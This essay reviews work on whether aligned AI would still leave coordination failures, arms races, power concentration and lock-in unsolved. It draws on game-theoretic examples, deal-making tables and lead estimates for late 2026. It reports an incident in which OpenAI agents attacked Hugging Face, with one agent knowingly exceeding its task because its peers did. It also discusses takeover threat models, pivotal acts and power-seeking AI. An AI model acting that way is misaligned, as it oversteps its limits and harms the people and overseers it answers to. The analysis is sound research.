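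Agents whose interests are very close can still reach an outcome that is bad for all of them, as a well-known puzzle called the traveller's dilemma shows. Two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If the numbers match, both players receive that amount. If they differ, both receive the lower number, except that the player who named it gets 2 extra and the other gets 2 less. The players' results never differ by more than 4, so their interests are very close. But if both plan to say 100, either can get 101 by saying 99. If both plan to say 99, either can get 100 by saying 98. The same reasoning applies at every number down to 2, and only when both say 2 can neither player gain by changing their number alone. Both then receive 2 when they could have had 100. Raising the upper limit to a million makes the loss far larger, although the players' results still differ by at most 4.

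The claim is therefore correct that such a failure can happen, but the example provides little evidence that it will, because the result depends on players who follow this reasoning through every step and cannot make binding promises. Human players often name high numbers when the bonus is small. An enforceable agreement to say 100 would also solve the problem, so the example matters most if advanced AI systems cannot make such agreements.

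The authors draw a moderate conclusion. They want more work on helping AI systems cooperate for their owners, and they note that AI could also help people resolve conflicts. They think such help could achieve a lot, because situations where one side can gain only at the other's expense are fairly rare in the real world.

### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose influence without a war or a sudden takeover. They start by noting that economies, governments and cultures need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This dependence gives institutions a reason to keep people reasonably satisfied, in addition to formal controls such as elections.

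AI could remove that reason by doing the work better and more cheaply. A government that gets its revenue from automated companies and its security from machines has less to fear from an angry population. Elections may continue, but citizens can no longer back up their votes by refusing to work or fight. Companies that grow rich through AI can also influence politics and culture, and the resulting laws and attitudes can make it easier to replace more people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose their influence over society in this way, and that this would be an existential catastrophe.

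Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that AI systems would fail together if people could align each one with its designers' intentions at little extra cost. He cited Kosoy's and Christiano's objections to Critch. People with loyal, capable advisers could learn that they were losing control and ask how to keep it. Greenblatt was more worried that a few people would use AI to seize power, which he saw as a different threat with different remedies.

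His objection is convincing when applied to people who own a share of the automated economy or control a government. They can instruct their AI systems to protect their interests, and they have the resources to follow the advice they get. Somebody who owns nothing and can no longer sell their labour might have an equally loyal AI adviser but no bargaining power. Good advice would help them mainly if they acted early, while employers and governments still needed them.

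But if the owners of AI prosper while everyone else loses influence, this is not a coordination problem as defined at the start, because the owners are better off than they would be under an agreement. The outcome could still be a disaster, but it lowers *k* only if the apparent winners are also worse off than under an agreement. This could happen if each government replaced its citizens with AI to keep up with rivals, when all the governments would have preferred to stop.

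### Training AI for a world that reacts

Two papers from 2026 make a more general case against relying on alignment. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to how developers train AI. They imagine three competing reservation systems in San Francisco that make phantom bookings to get tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. By the end of the evening, fully booked restaurants have empty tables, and hundreds of people cannot get dinner.

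This example withstands Christiano's objection better than the production web does. Each phantom booking improves the user's chance of getting a table, so a loyal assistant might well make one unless the user objects to the method. But when all the assistants do this, everyone is worse off. An obvious remedy is for restaurants to charge a deposit.

The usual approach to AI design has been called "solipsistic" because it treats the rest of the world as a fixed environment. In the standard mathematical model, P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the world moves to state s′ when the system takes action a in state s, and training assumes that these chances stay fixed. But people and other machines change their behaviour once they see what the system does, so the chances depend on the system's policy π and should be written P_π(s′ | s, a). A system that exploits old patterns aggressively gives others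 more reason to change them, so its training goes out of date sooner.

A superintelligence might be able to predict those reactions. Trivedi and colleagues reply that past data don't cover a world with that system in it, that people respond to predictions about themselves, and that there are too many possible combinations to calculate. They add that people may reject even a well-predicted outcome if they had no say in it, and cooperation then breaks down. These limits are real, but human negotiators face them too and still make treaties. An AI system could also keep learning after its release, and it could propose a measure such as a deposit on restaurant bookings without a perfect forecast.

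One of the three opposing views the paper considers is that a single well-aligned system would be safer than many interacting ones, which can race, collude or reach deadlock. The paper's reply is that even a single system has to deal with people and institutions that react to it, and would have nothing else to correct it if its alignment were slightly wrong. This reply is fair for any system that shares the world with independent actors. It is weaker for a singleton that can set the rules for all of them, although the lack of outside correction then becomes more dangerous.

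Others expect competition to produce cooperation naturally, because people abandon or regulate systems that behave badly. Trivedi and colleagues reply that this requires repeated dealings with identifiable partners, some way to punish cheats, and enough time for cooperation to develop before serious damage occurs. AI agents are often anonymous, and their operators can replace them or hide behind shell companies. This is a serious problem in online markets, but the great powers meet more of the conditions because they are few, know one another and will deal with each other for a long time. They may still not have enough time for cooperation to develop, since a single war could do permanent damage.

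The last opposing view the paper considers is that AI has not yet caused a catastrophic coordination failure. In response, the paper cites recommendation systems that increase polarisation, pricing programs that learn to keep prices high, and the 2010 Flash Crash, when automated trading contributed to a sudden fall in share prices. It also warns that by the time the evidence is undeniable, the technology may be too entrenched to change easily. The examples show that systems can meet their specifications and still do harm together. But these were narrow programs with little or no grasp of their owners' wider interests, so they are weak evidence about a superintelligence that could understand the harm and tell its owner about it.

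### Whether alignment carries over to groups

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, argues that alignment "does not compose". Even if each system meets an agreed standard, a group of them may not, and a well-behaved group may still cause harm when it interacts with human institutions. People would have to establish alignment again at each level.

In one of his examples, every AI assistant does what its user asks, yet the users could all lose a service they wanted to keep. Public bodies invite comments, applications and legal filings on the assumption that each takes time or money to prepare. If every citizen has an assistant that can write hundreds of them for almost nothing, the office that reads them may stop functioning.

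The experimental evidence is weaker. Großmann cites work by Shen and colleagues, who found that organisations of several AI agents met business goals more effectively than single agents but scored worse on ethics. He acknowledges that none of the group studies he cites establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. A real incident he mentions has the same limitation. When OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, one of them noted that the attack was outside its intended task, but it carried on because its peers were doing it. The group clearly influenced the agent, but the agent must already have been misaligned to knowingly exceed its task.

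Großmann agrees with the view that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects depend on people and institutions, but adds that institutions also change in response to AI and can create new risks as they do. He also considers the objection that alignment only has to prevent catastrophes. He replies that nobody can identify every catastrophe in advance, because small changes in a complex society can have large effects.

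That uncertainty is a good reason to monitor AI systems after their release, as he recommends, but it doesn't show that most collective failures would matter for the long-term future. An office that receives too many applications can introduce a fee or limit each person to one, just as a restaurant can ask for a deposit. A failure does great harm to the long-term future only if nobody can reverse it. A war that ends civilisation would be irreversible, and a bad division of power or of resources in space may be too.

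## The case that the key agreements must come before superintelligence

People who take this position accept that aligned superintelligence could solve many coordination problems, but they doubt that anyone will ask it to in time, or that the people who control it will want to. MacAskill and Moorhouse make this reply to the deferral argument, which is that we should leave every problem except alignment until superintelligence can help. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they describe several ways waiting could have serious consequences.

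### What waiting could cost

Some problems will arrive before AI is good enough to manage them. A system well short of superintelligence might help a small group take over a country or an AI company. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than a takeover by AI itself, because the AI would be helping willing people who already hold some power. A later superintelligence might be able to design a fairer constitution, but the people who had seized control would own that system.

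Institutions may also be too slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate that pace, they imagine the past century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. AI could draft a treaty in seconds, but ministers would still have to understand it and legislatures vote on it.

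MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that rules on procurement and data privacy could keep the best AI systems out of government at critical moments. Leaders may still let AI advisers do most of the thinking, as a supporter of deferral could argue. But politicians could already get better advice by listening to impartial experts, and they often choose loyal acquaintances instead. Governments can remove some of these obstacles without a treaty, by changing the rules and training their staff early.

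Existing rules can also last a long time. Governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, and those norms could affect how large a drone army each country later builds. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. They noted that the last significant agreement had barely changed in nearly 60 years.

A precedent need not be permanent. If every power would gain from replacing an old rule, better AI negotiators should make the change easier. The danger of being stuck with an old rule is greatest when someone benefits from it and can block its replacement. Space may be such a case, because a settled star system could be easier to defend than to attack, and whoever arrived first could then keep it indefinitely. In that case, a rule for sharing out the stars would have to be in force before the settlers left.

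That rule could be modest. One proposal is an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System, either for now or without widespread approval. Governments could then use superintelligence to work out a fair division before settlement began. Today's negotiators would only have to agree on a delay, which is much easier than agreeing on who should own the galaxy.

The choice of leaders matters too. Political terms usually last years, and replacing a chief executive can take months or longer. If an intelligence explosion takes only a year or two, the leaders in place at the start will probably make most of the important decisions. One leader might ask superintelligence for a treaty that rivals could accept, while another might ask how to defeat those rivals. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want people to help responsible candidates and companies now. AI researchers,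 for example, could jointly refuse to work for firms that cross certain lines, but they will lose most of this influence once AI can do their jobs.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait, such as drug discovery, nanotechnology and technology for reshaping people's preferences, the last of which they expect late in the intelligence explosion. They would still like a few people to develop early expertise in nanotechnology and preference-shaping. Their list of things to prepare for includes concentrated power, competitive pressure, the rights of digital minds and the ownership of space. It makes sense to treat these differently from drug discovery, because a bargain may no longer be possible once one side doesn't need it, while a drug that arrives late still works.

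### A bargain that depends on not knowing who will win

A promise between rivals is the clearest example of a disappearing bargain. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could agree, before either has superintelligence, that whichever develops it first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits.

Suppose countries A and B are in a race whose winner will control all future resources and whose loser will get nothing. A has a 20% chance of winning and B has an 80% chance. They could instead agree that A will get 20% of the resources and B 80%, whoever wins. The table compares this deal with the race, counting control of all the resources as 1.

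| | A: certain 20% | A: 20% chance of everything | B: certain 80% | B: 80% chance of everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value grows as the square root of resources | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Value is proportional to resources | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

When value is the square root of resources, each additional unit matters less than the one before. A's guaranteed 20% share is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while the gamble is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.20. The deal more than doubles A's expected value, and B gains as well. A would accept any guaranteed share above 4%, since √0.04 = 0.20, and B would accept anything above 64%. Every division that gives A between 4% and 36% is therefore better for both than racing.

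Once B has won, it can keep everything and get 1, or share and get 0.89, so it no longer has a selfish reason to make the deal. A superintelligence loyal to B could understand that both countries would have agreed to the deal a year earlier and still advise B to keep everything.

If value is proportional to resources, the certain share and the gamble are worth the same, so this motive for a deal disappears. Somebody who wants to fill as many galaxies as possible with happy people might value resources this way, because the billionth galaxy can hold as many people as the first. They could still want a deal if racing wasted resources. If it destroyed a tenth of all resources, for instance, A's gamble would be worth only 0.18 instead of 0.2.

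A's motive to make a deal also weakens if it expects the winner to be merciful. If the winner always leaves the loser 5%, A with square-root utility would need a guarantee of about 14%, instead of 4%, before it preferred a deal.

The argument assumes that governments care more about security than about getting as much as possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the enormous wealth at stake should make leaders care less about their exact share. That is plausible for leaders who mainly want their citizens to live well, but a leader who values supremacy for its own sake might prefer to gamble on winning it.

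### Forethought's case for making deals early

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) develops this idea in detail. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. The paper compares early deals to insurance. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from signing a contract before lightning strikes the house, but not afterwards.

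In its main example, the United States and China have equal chances of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each power values every tenfold increase equally, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The gamble is therefore worth the same to each power as a guaranteed 100 units, which is two tenfold increases above 1 and two below 10,000. Both would prefer an even split, which would give each of them 5,000.

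Together, the two powers need a little over 200 units to prefer a deal, which leaves a surplus of about 9,800 to divide. The surplus shrinks as one side pulls ahead.

| Chance that the leading power wins | Surplus from a deal, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 |
| 90% | 6,016 |
| 95% | 3,688 |
| 99% | 879 |

An even split stays acceptable to both sides until the leader's chance of winning reaches about 92%. At 99%, the leader would demand at least 91% of everything.

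Forethought also argues that waiting reduces the expected surplus from a deal, even when nobody knows which way the odds will move. Suppose the leader has a 70% chance today, and next year that figure is equally likely to be 50% or 90%. A deal today has a surplus of about 9,353. Next year the surplus will be 9,800 at 50% or 6,016 at 90%, an average of 7,908. The average is lower because the surplus falls more when the odds move towards certainty than it rises when they move towards even. The leader may still want to hold out for better terms, but the weaker power can offer it a larger share to settle now.

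Factors other than AI research could change the odds. In a podcast introduced in Forethought's *ForeWord*, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and how this might affect a bargain with China.

These calculations assume that the two powers agree on the odds. If each believes it has a 95% chance of winning, each will demand about 6,310 units, and no division of 10,000 can satisfy both. A deal becomes impossible when both put their own chances above about 92% under the tenfold rule, or above about 71% under the square root rule from the earlier example. Governments in the middle of a race could easily be that confident, so an early deal may fail even though both sides would benefit from it on any realistic view of their chances.

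The paper's case also extends beyond the two powers' own interests. Unlike a single ruler, two independent powers could compare their systems and engage in moral trade, an exchange between parties with different values that makes the world better by each party's standards.

Individuals could make early deals too. Suppose Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if the future turns out rich and 10 if it turns out poor, and both outcomes are equally likely. Annie doesn't mind risk, but Bob does. Bob promises her 30 units in the rich future, and she promises him 8 in the poor one. Her average rises from 55 to 66, and Bob's worst result rises from 10 to 18.

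People could also trade on moral questions. Someone who believes resources will do far more good if a certain moral theory is true could buy a claim that pays out only in that case. The seller would be someone who cares less about that case, and an AI arbiter that both trust would later decide whether the theory is true. If the two are equally wealthy, the buyer can at most double their own resources in that case, however much they think is at stake.

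The great powers have no court to enforce their deal. In response to *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, Forethought's summary of the paper, one reader objected that powerful parties have often broken earlier promises. Forethought discusses several remedies, including an AI enforcer that both powers build together. Forethought is fairly unsure whether a deal this large is possible, though more hopeful than not.

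### Fixing choices made in ignorance

Uncertainty makes these deals possible, but it also makes foolish deals more likely, which Forethought treats as the main objection. A person might give away a claim on future resources because they didn't understand what it could be used for. They might later see that the decision was bad even given what they knew at the time, unlike a decision to buy insurance against a fire that never happens. When people can no longer earn wealth by working, they may never recover from such a mistake.

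Russia's privatisation in the 1990s shows how this can happen. The government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about share markets, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums. A small group of insiders ended up with most of the wealth.

Forethought proposes several safeguards. People might have to pass a test of understanding before they could make a deal. A court or an AI judge could later cancel agreements that were clearly unwise when the parties made them, and the parties could write a clause allowing this into the deal. The law could stop anyone from committing more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim. It could also restrict what owners do with the resources, for example by forbidding weapons.

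Most of these safeguards suit individuals better than states. Nobody can make a government take a test, and a court that could cancel a treaty between great powers would need power over both. Yet Forethought considers deals between great powers the most promising kind, though also the hardest to achieve.

The limit on how much a party can commit works better for states. Suppose two powers have equal chances of winning everything, and value grows as the square root of resources. Racing is worth 0.50 to each, and an even split is worth 0.71. If the winner promises the loser only 10%, the value to each is 0.5 × √0.9 + 0.5 × √0.1, or about 0.63, which is almost two thirds of the gain over racing that an even split would bring. The winner would also have less to gain by breaking the smaller promise, and if the terms turned out to be unwise, they would not bind most resources.

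States could also limit how long a deal lasts. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. Forethought suggests that this may have made the treaty possible. But a power that has pulled ahead by the review can demand better terms, and both sides may race for advantage as the date approaches. A short treaty between A and B could therefore postpone the contest without giving A the lasting security that made the bargain attractive.

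### How AI could make an arrangement last

The harm from a bad agreement also depends on how hard it is to undo. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI could make lock-in possible on a scale that human institutions have never managed. Lock-in means that an arrangement of power or values becomes very hard to change for a very long time. They think institutions run by AGI could pursue a chosen set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

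Human regimes change partly because their founders die and their successors want different things. Later officials can also reinterpret a written constitution, since the people who wrote it are no longer there to object. An AI system could keep exact digital copies of the original values in many places and use error correction to repair any damage. If a situation arose that the founders had not foreseen, officials could consult an AI that understood in detail what the founders wanted. The officials could be AI systems themselves, which need not age or gradually change their values.

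A group with an AGI could make its wishes permanent only if its institution also had enough power to defend itself against outsiders. Finnveden and colleagues consider the case in which most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up such an institution. A stable agreement between A and B could meet that condition, so its terms are very important.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how such a treaty might work. Each country would build the terms into its automated military in a way the other could verify, so that its forces would refuse orders to break them. The treaty could last indefinitely, even if both countries came to regret it.

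A needs some of this permanence, because a promise that lapses when B wins is worthless. But permanence is much less dangerous in an agreement about shares than in one about values. If a treaty gives A 20% of future resources, its people can still change how they use them as they learn more, which they couldn't do if the treaty prescribed the purpose of every galaxy. Forethought suggests that early deals could cover only ownership, which is probably the best answer to the objection that they lock in ignorance. The shares could still be unfair, particularly to countries that had no part in the negotiations.

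### Using present AI to reason and bargain better first

If people must make important agreements before superintelligence, they could use weaker AI to improve them. Douglas (2025), in *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory*, argues that almost nobody wants the world to end, so if people destroy it, the cause will be poor reasoning, failures of collective action or institutions that nobody could steer. He thinks a society that became good enough at reasoning, acting collectively and steering its institutions could largely eliminate the risk of destroying itself.

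Douglas suggests that this work may deserve higher priority than technical alignment. His plan reverses the order of the deferral argument. Existing AI would first help people coordinate, and they could then work on alignment for as long as they need. One commenter doubted that any level of competence would make a society safe forever. Douglas agreed that the realistic aim is to reach a point where people can keep solving problems as they appear.

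Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes what the tools might look like. One would privately interview 3 to 300 people, work out where they agree and disagree, and revise a proposal until it had broad support. Another would have AI delegates negotiate through a neutral mediator. A cheap AI arbitrator could settle disputes that now cost too much to take to court.

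Forethought considers group discussion tools fairly feasible with current technology. Important negotiations are harder because they need a level of security that doesn't yet exist and delegates that serve a person's real interests instead of flattering them. Even an excellent mediator could not remove every reason to lie, since a seller who would accept 50 can sometimes get a better price by claiming to need 80.

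The tools could also help people cooperate to harm others. Companies could use confidential negotiation to fix prices, and a small group could use it to plan a coup. Forethought still expects some versions of the tools to do more good than harm, partly because the rest of society could use them to organise against such groups. It has not yet worked out which versions to build.

There is little evidence so far that AI tools improve international agreements. The World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025) describes climate negotiation work in Bonn that used tools from the company ComplexChaos. The article quotes OpenAI praising the results, but OpenAI supplies AI models to ComplexChaos, so it is not a neutral judge. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, calls the area immature and suggests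 that a few hundred thoughtful people should work on it for now.

Douglas acknowledges that society may need to become far better at coordination before it is safe, and that adopting the tools could be hardest in international negotiations and democratic oversight, where they would matter a great deal. He adds that governments may need more power to stop dangerous technologies, and citizens would then need more power over governments to prevent a lasting dictatorship. He also thinks keeping institutions true to their purposes could be difficult in ways similar to AI alignment.

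A commenter compared language models with the internet, which in 1980 might have looked like it would greatly help people make sensible decisions, but made things both better and worse. Douglas expects the same of current models by default. He sees some advantages over the internet's early days, including that few people control advanced AI and that some of them fear extinction. He also accepts that the plan fails if AI improves too fast. He thinks the tools that everyone must use could run on existing models, and that the more advanced tools, which fewer people need, are mostly for negotiating internationally and overseeing AI companies.

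Better tools would also leave some real conflicts of values unresolved. Douglas mentions people who would accept a substantial risk from misaligned AI for the chance of medical advances in time to save their families. They may fully understand the danger and still want to go ahead. Anyone who wants them to wait would have to offer them something in return or overrule them.

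## Whether power will end up in one place or many

A treaty between two powers matters only while both exist. The singleton argument depends on the assumption that one power will prevail, while the multipolar objection depends on several lasting. Solving alignment does not settle which is right, because a loyal AI can help its owner conquer everyone else, but the others can also use loyal AIs to resist.

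### Routes to a single power

An intelligence explosion could put one developer or state far ahead of the others. If that lead keeps growing, rivals may have to accept the leader's terms without a fight.

A power with a smaller lead could seize control by sabotaging the others. Writers on AI risk use the term "pivotal act" for a step that stops everyone else from building dangerous AI. Seth Herd, in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, expects such a step to be difficult if AI improves gradually. An early system would have to break into rival projects' computers and then watch the whole world for new projects, and a failed attempt could lead to nuclear war. A seizure could also begin inside the leading project, since a faction that took over the company or government running it would gain its lead.

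Herd hopes for a treaty instead. The first groups to control superhuman AI would declare a worldwide halt to further development, share the benefits widely enough to win over other governments, and use their own systems to enforce the halt. Governments could also merge their power more slowly, without a single founding event. They might take over their AI companies, pool computing power and inspections with allies, and eventually leave the important decisions to a common authority.

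Power can end up in one place through a compounding lead or a seizure only if one side is ahead. Equally powerful sides can instead sign a treaty or merge, but they must already coordinate well to do so.

### When a lead is decisive

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare three lengths of time. Attack time is how long the leading AI needs to prepare and carry out an attack that would permanently disable an undefended rival. Defence time is how long the rival needs to prepare a defence that would stop it. Lag is how far the rival is behind. The leader ends up alone if

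attack time < lag + defence time.

Suppose an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 3. A rival that is 15 days behind has its defence ready on day 18 and survives. A rival that is 60 days behind isn't ready until day 63, which is too late. The inequality favours the leader, since a rival that can defend as fast as the leader can attack still loses if it is behind at all. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are writing about AI systems that seek power for themselves, but the same comparison applies to systems working for governments.

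A leader that can attack may still prefer not to. If victory has a value of 1, peace with a rival 0.5 and a failed attack 0.4, attacking is worthwhile when the chance of success is above about 17%. If retaliation reduces the value of a failed attack to 0, the chance must be above 50%. If the leader also values peace at 0.9, it must be above 90%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that leaders will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty.

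More rivals make an attack less attractive, because the leader must defeat all of them and may not know that it is the leader. If it has an independent 90% chance of defeating each of five rivals, it has only a 59% chance of defeating all five. The chances may not be independent, because a method that defeats one rival's computers could work on the others too.

### How strongly AI research feeds on itself

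A head start is worth more if AI research accelerates under its own power. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when progress would keep speeding up even if nobody added researchers or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from more than 50 tests, and they multiply three quantities:

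- the return to research, which they put at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have each roughly tripled every year;
- the proportional increase in research effort that comes from one more index point, which nobody has measured well;
- the response of the index to better algorithms, which they put at about 6.5.

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. If *r* is the unknown quantity, this requires 1 × *r* × 6.5 > 1, so each index point would have to increase research effort by more than about 15%.

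Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual productivity gain per index point from a survey in which engineers at the AI company Anthropic said that AI had made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 index points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. A fourfold increase spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% per point. To reach 15% per point, the engineers would have to be more than nine times as productive. Even the fourfold figure is probably too high, and faster engineers don't speed up the parts of research that are limited by computing power.

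An average over 16 points can hide a rise near the end, however, and there are signs of one. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its researchers. Its 2025 models did better half the time, while Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. But Cunningham and colleagues note that the easiest improvements may run out, that experiments may need more chips than anyone can supply, and that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. They conclude that AI is probably not yet accelerating its own progress but might do so soon.

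The acceleration could also be narrow. AI may improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, and more slowly at running factories or armies. A company could then be years ahead in AI research and still be unable to defeat a state.

### Who is ahead in late 2026

The lead among publicly available AI models changes often. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023, according to an index produced by the research organisation Epoch AI. Between then and June 2026, seventeen models held the lead, for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led longest, at 98 days.

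This count makes the race look more open than it was, because it tracks models rather than companies. o1 replaced o1-mini, another OpenAI model, which had led for 96 days, so OpenAI was in front for over six months. However, some changes at the top were too small to be statistically significant, so the leading companies were closer to a tie than the ranking suggests.

The ranking of countries has been steadier. Every model that has led the index since 2023 came from the United States, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In late 2026, 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimated the gap at six and a half months, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimated it at six to seven.

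Commentators disagree about whether the gap between Chinese and American models is growing or shrinking. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that it may grow to nine months because of American export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports that China is closing the gap quickly, and that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, almost matched Anthropic's best model at a fraction of the cost. In a test included in the article, seven models built a website for an imaginary coffee shop, which cost $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5. Most of the models produced a fully working site, so the task was too easy to show which was most capable.

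Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, spread capability beyond the leading companies. Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI found that the best of these were four months behind the best closed models between January and May 2026. They counted an open model as having caught up if they could not statistically rule it out. When they required a higher score, the lag was six months. The true gap is probably larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies do not always release their best systems.

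The number of rivals depends on what counts as a rival. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. If each government took control of the companies in its territory, there would be only two rivals.

### Why small leads today do not settle the matter

The same lag in months can mean a much larger gap in ability if progress speeds up. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The table shows how far behind a rival would be at that pace and at four times that pace.

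| Rival's lag | Gap at 14 points a year | Gap at 56 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 point | 5 points |
| 7 months | 8 points | 33 points |
| 14 months | 16 points | 65 points |

A gap of 33 points is roughly the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three years apart. In either case, the rival would reach the leader's present level seven months later if it could follow the same path at the same speed. But during those months, the leader could use abilities that its rival could not match. Better AI should also shorten the time the leader needs to prepare an attack, so a lag that is harmless today could become decisive even if it stayed the same length.

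The lag might grow, because China stays close largely by learning from American work. ChinaTalk compares this to cycling, where a rider saves energy by staying behind the leader. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, use methods that others have already proved, and pick up ideas from papers and conversations. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind. A company in an intelligence explosion might keep its best models for its own research, which would leave followers with much less to copy.

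Computing power may also come to matter more. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. This advantage has given it a lead of only about half a year during a period when human researchers have been the main source of ideas. Once AI systems do most of the research, a country with more chips will be able to run more AI researchers.

A spy who copied the leading model's files would let a rival catch up at once, although the rival would still need enough chips to run the model. The leader could also give up part of its lead to make its systems safer. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. If no lead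 ever feels safe, the leader may keep racing even when it is well ahead, and the country behind will have more reason to fear the leader's intentions.

### Whether attack beats defence

In computer security, whether attackers or defenders have the advantage can depend on how much effort both sides invest. Suppose a system has 100 flaws and the attacker and defender can each find one. They will almost certainly find different flaws, so the attack succeeds. If the defender finds and repairs 90, an attacker who finds 10 at random still has about a 67% chance of finding one that is still open. The attack usually fails only when the defender has repaired nearly all the flaws. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite research suggesting that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, and that it may pass to defenders as both invest more.

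AI has begun to increase that investment. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had let partners use the model to find and repair flaws before its public release. This is a good sign for defence, because attackers don't normally disclose the flaws they find. But Anthropic chose who got this early access, and a government that kept such a model secret could repair its own systems while saving the flaws it found in everyone else's for use in attacks.

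Software is also only one kind of weapon. A country can still retaliate with missiles from hidden submarines after an enemy has broken into its computers, as long as the submarines' crews or control systems can act independently. A superintelligence might find ways to locate the submarines or stop the missiles, but nobody knows how long that would take.

### Whether several powers could last

If no one gains a decisive lead, several powers will have superintelligence at the same time. Herd thinks a handful of them might coexist for a while but not indefinitely. He expects the first systems to follow their owners' orders, partly because people who run AI projects like power and partly because obedience seems easier to build than good values. As such systems spread, any owner could tell one to hide, build factories underground or far from Earth, improve itself there and attack when it was ready.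 Herd thinks whoever did this first would probably win. Peaceful owners would therefore have reason to fear ruthless ones, and perhaps to act before them. He grants that the world has survived a similar standoff with nuclear weapons, but with only nine participants so far.

The number of powers matters a great deal in this argument. Suppose each has a 1% chance per decade of launching a catastrophic attack. The chance of getting through a century without an attack is about 61% with five powers and below 1% with 50. Limiting the number therefore gives the risk from each power more time to fall, as Christiano expects it to.

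A secret project would also find it harder to catch up undetected than Herd's account suggests. If it starts with 1% of the computing power of the states it hopes to defeat and grows at the same rate, it will stay at 1%. If its computing power doubles every six months while theirs doubles every year, it would still need almost seven years to catch up, and during that time it would have to hide its factories, energy use and waste heat from other superintelligent systems. The danger is greater if those states have agreed to limit their own growth, because a cheat can then overtake them more easily.

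With some weapons, an attacker might not need to match its target in size. Eli Tyre, whose related analysis Herd quotes, says that a first strike becomes attractive if wars are decided by weapons that can be developed cheaply or quietly and that favour the attacker or the more intelligent side. An engineered disease might be one. Tyre considers these conditions likely, since aggressors will look for weapons that meet them. An attacker needs only one such weapon, so defenders have to prepare for all of them. This is the best reason to doubt that a balance of power would last forever, but it doesn't show whether the balance would last ten years or ten thousand.

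Coordination would still matter even if a balance of power were short-lived. If several powers exist for 30 years before a single power replaces them, their bargaining could determine whether the change comes by treaty or by war, and what rights the losers keep.

### What a single power would cost

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that many superintelligences would be safer for humanity than one. They imagine that each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a large number survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned, and people may survive as members of a coalition.

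How much this helps depends on how many allies humanity needs. With 50 independent systems, each with a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least three are aligned is about 89%. If humanity needs 15, the chance is less than one in ten thousand, far worse than the 10% chance with a single system. Systems built by similar methods may also share the same faults, in which case it could easily turn out that none are aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that long wars between the systems could kill bystanders, and that frequent enough conflict could make the single system safer after all.

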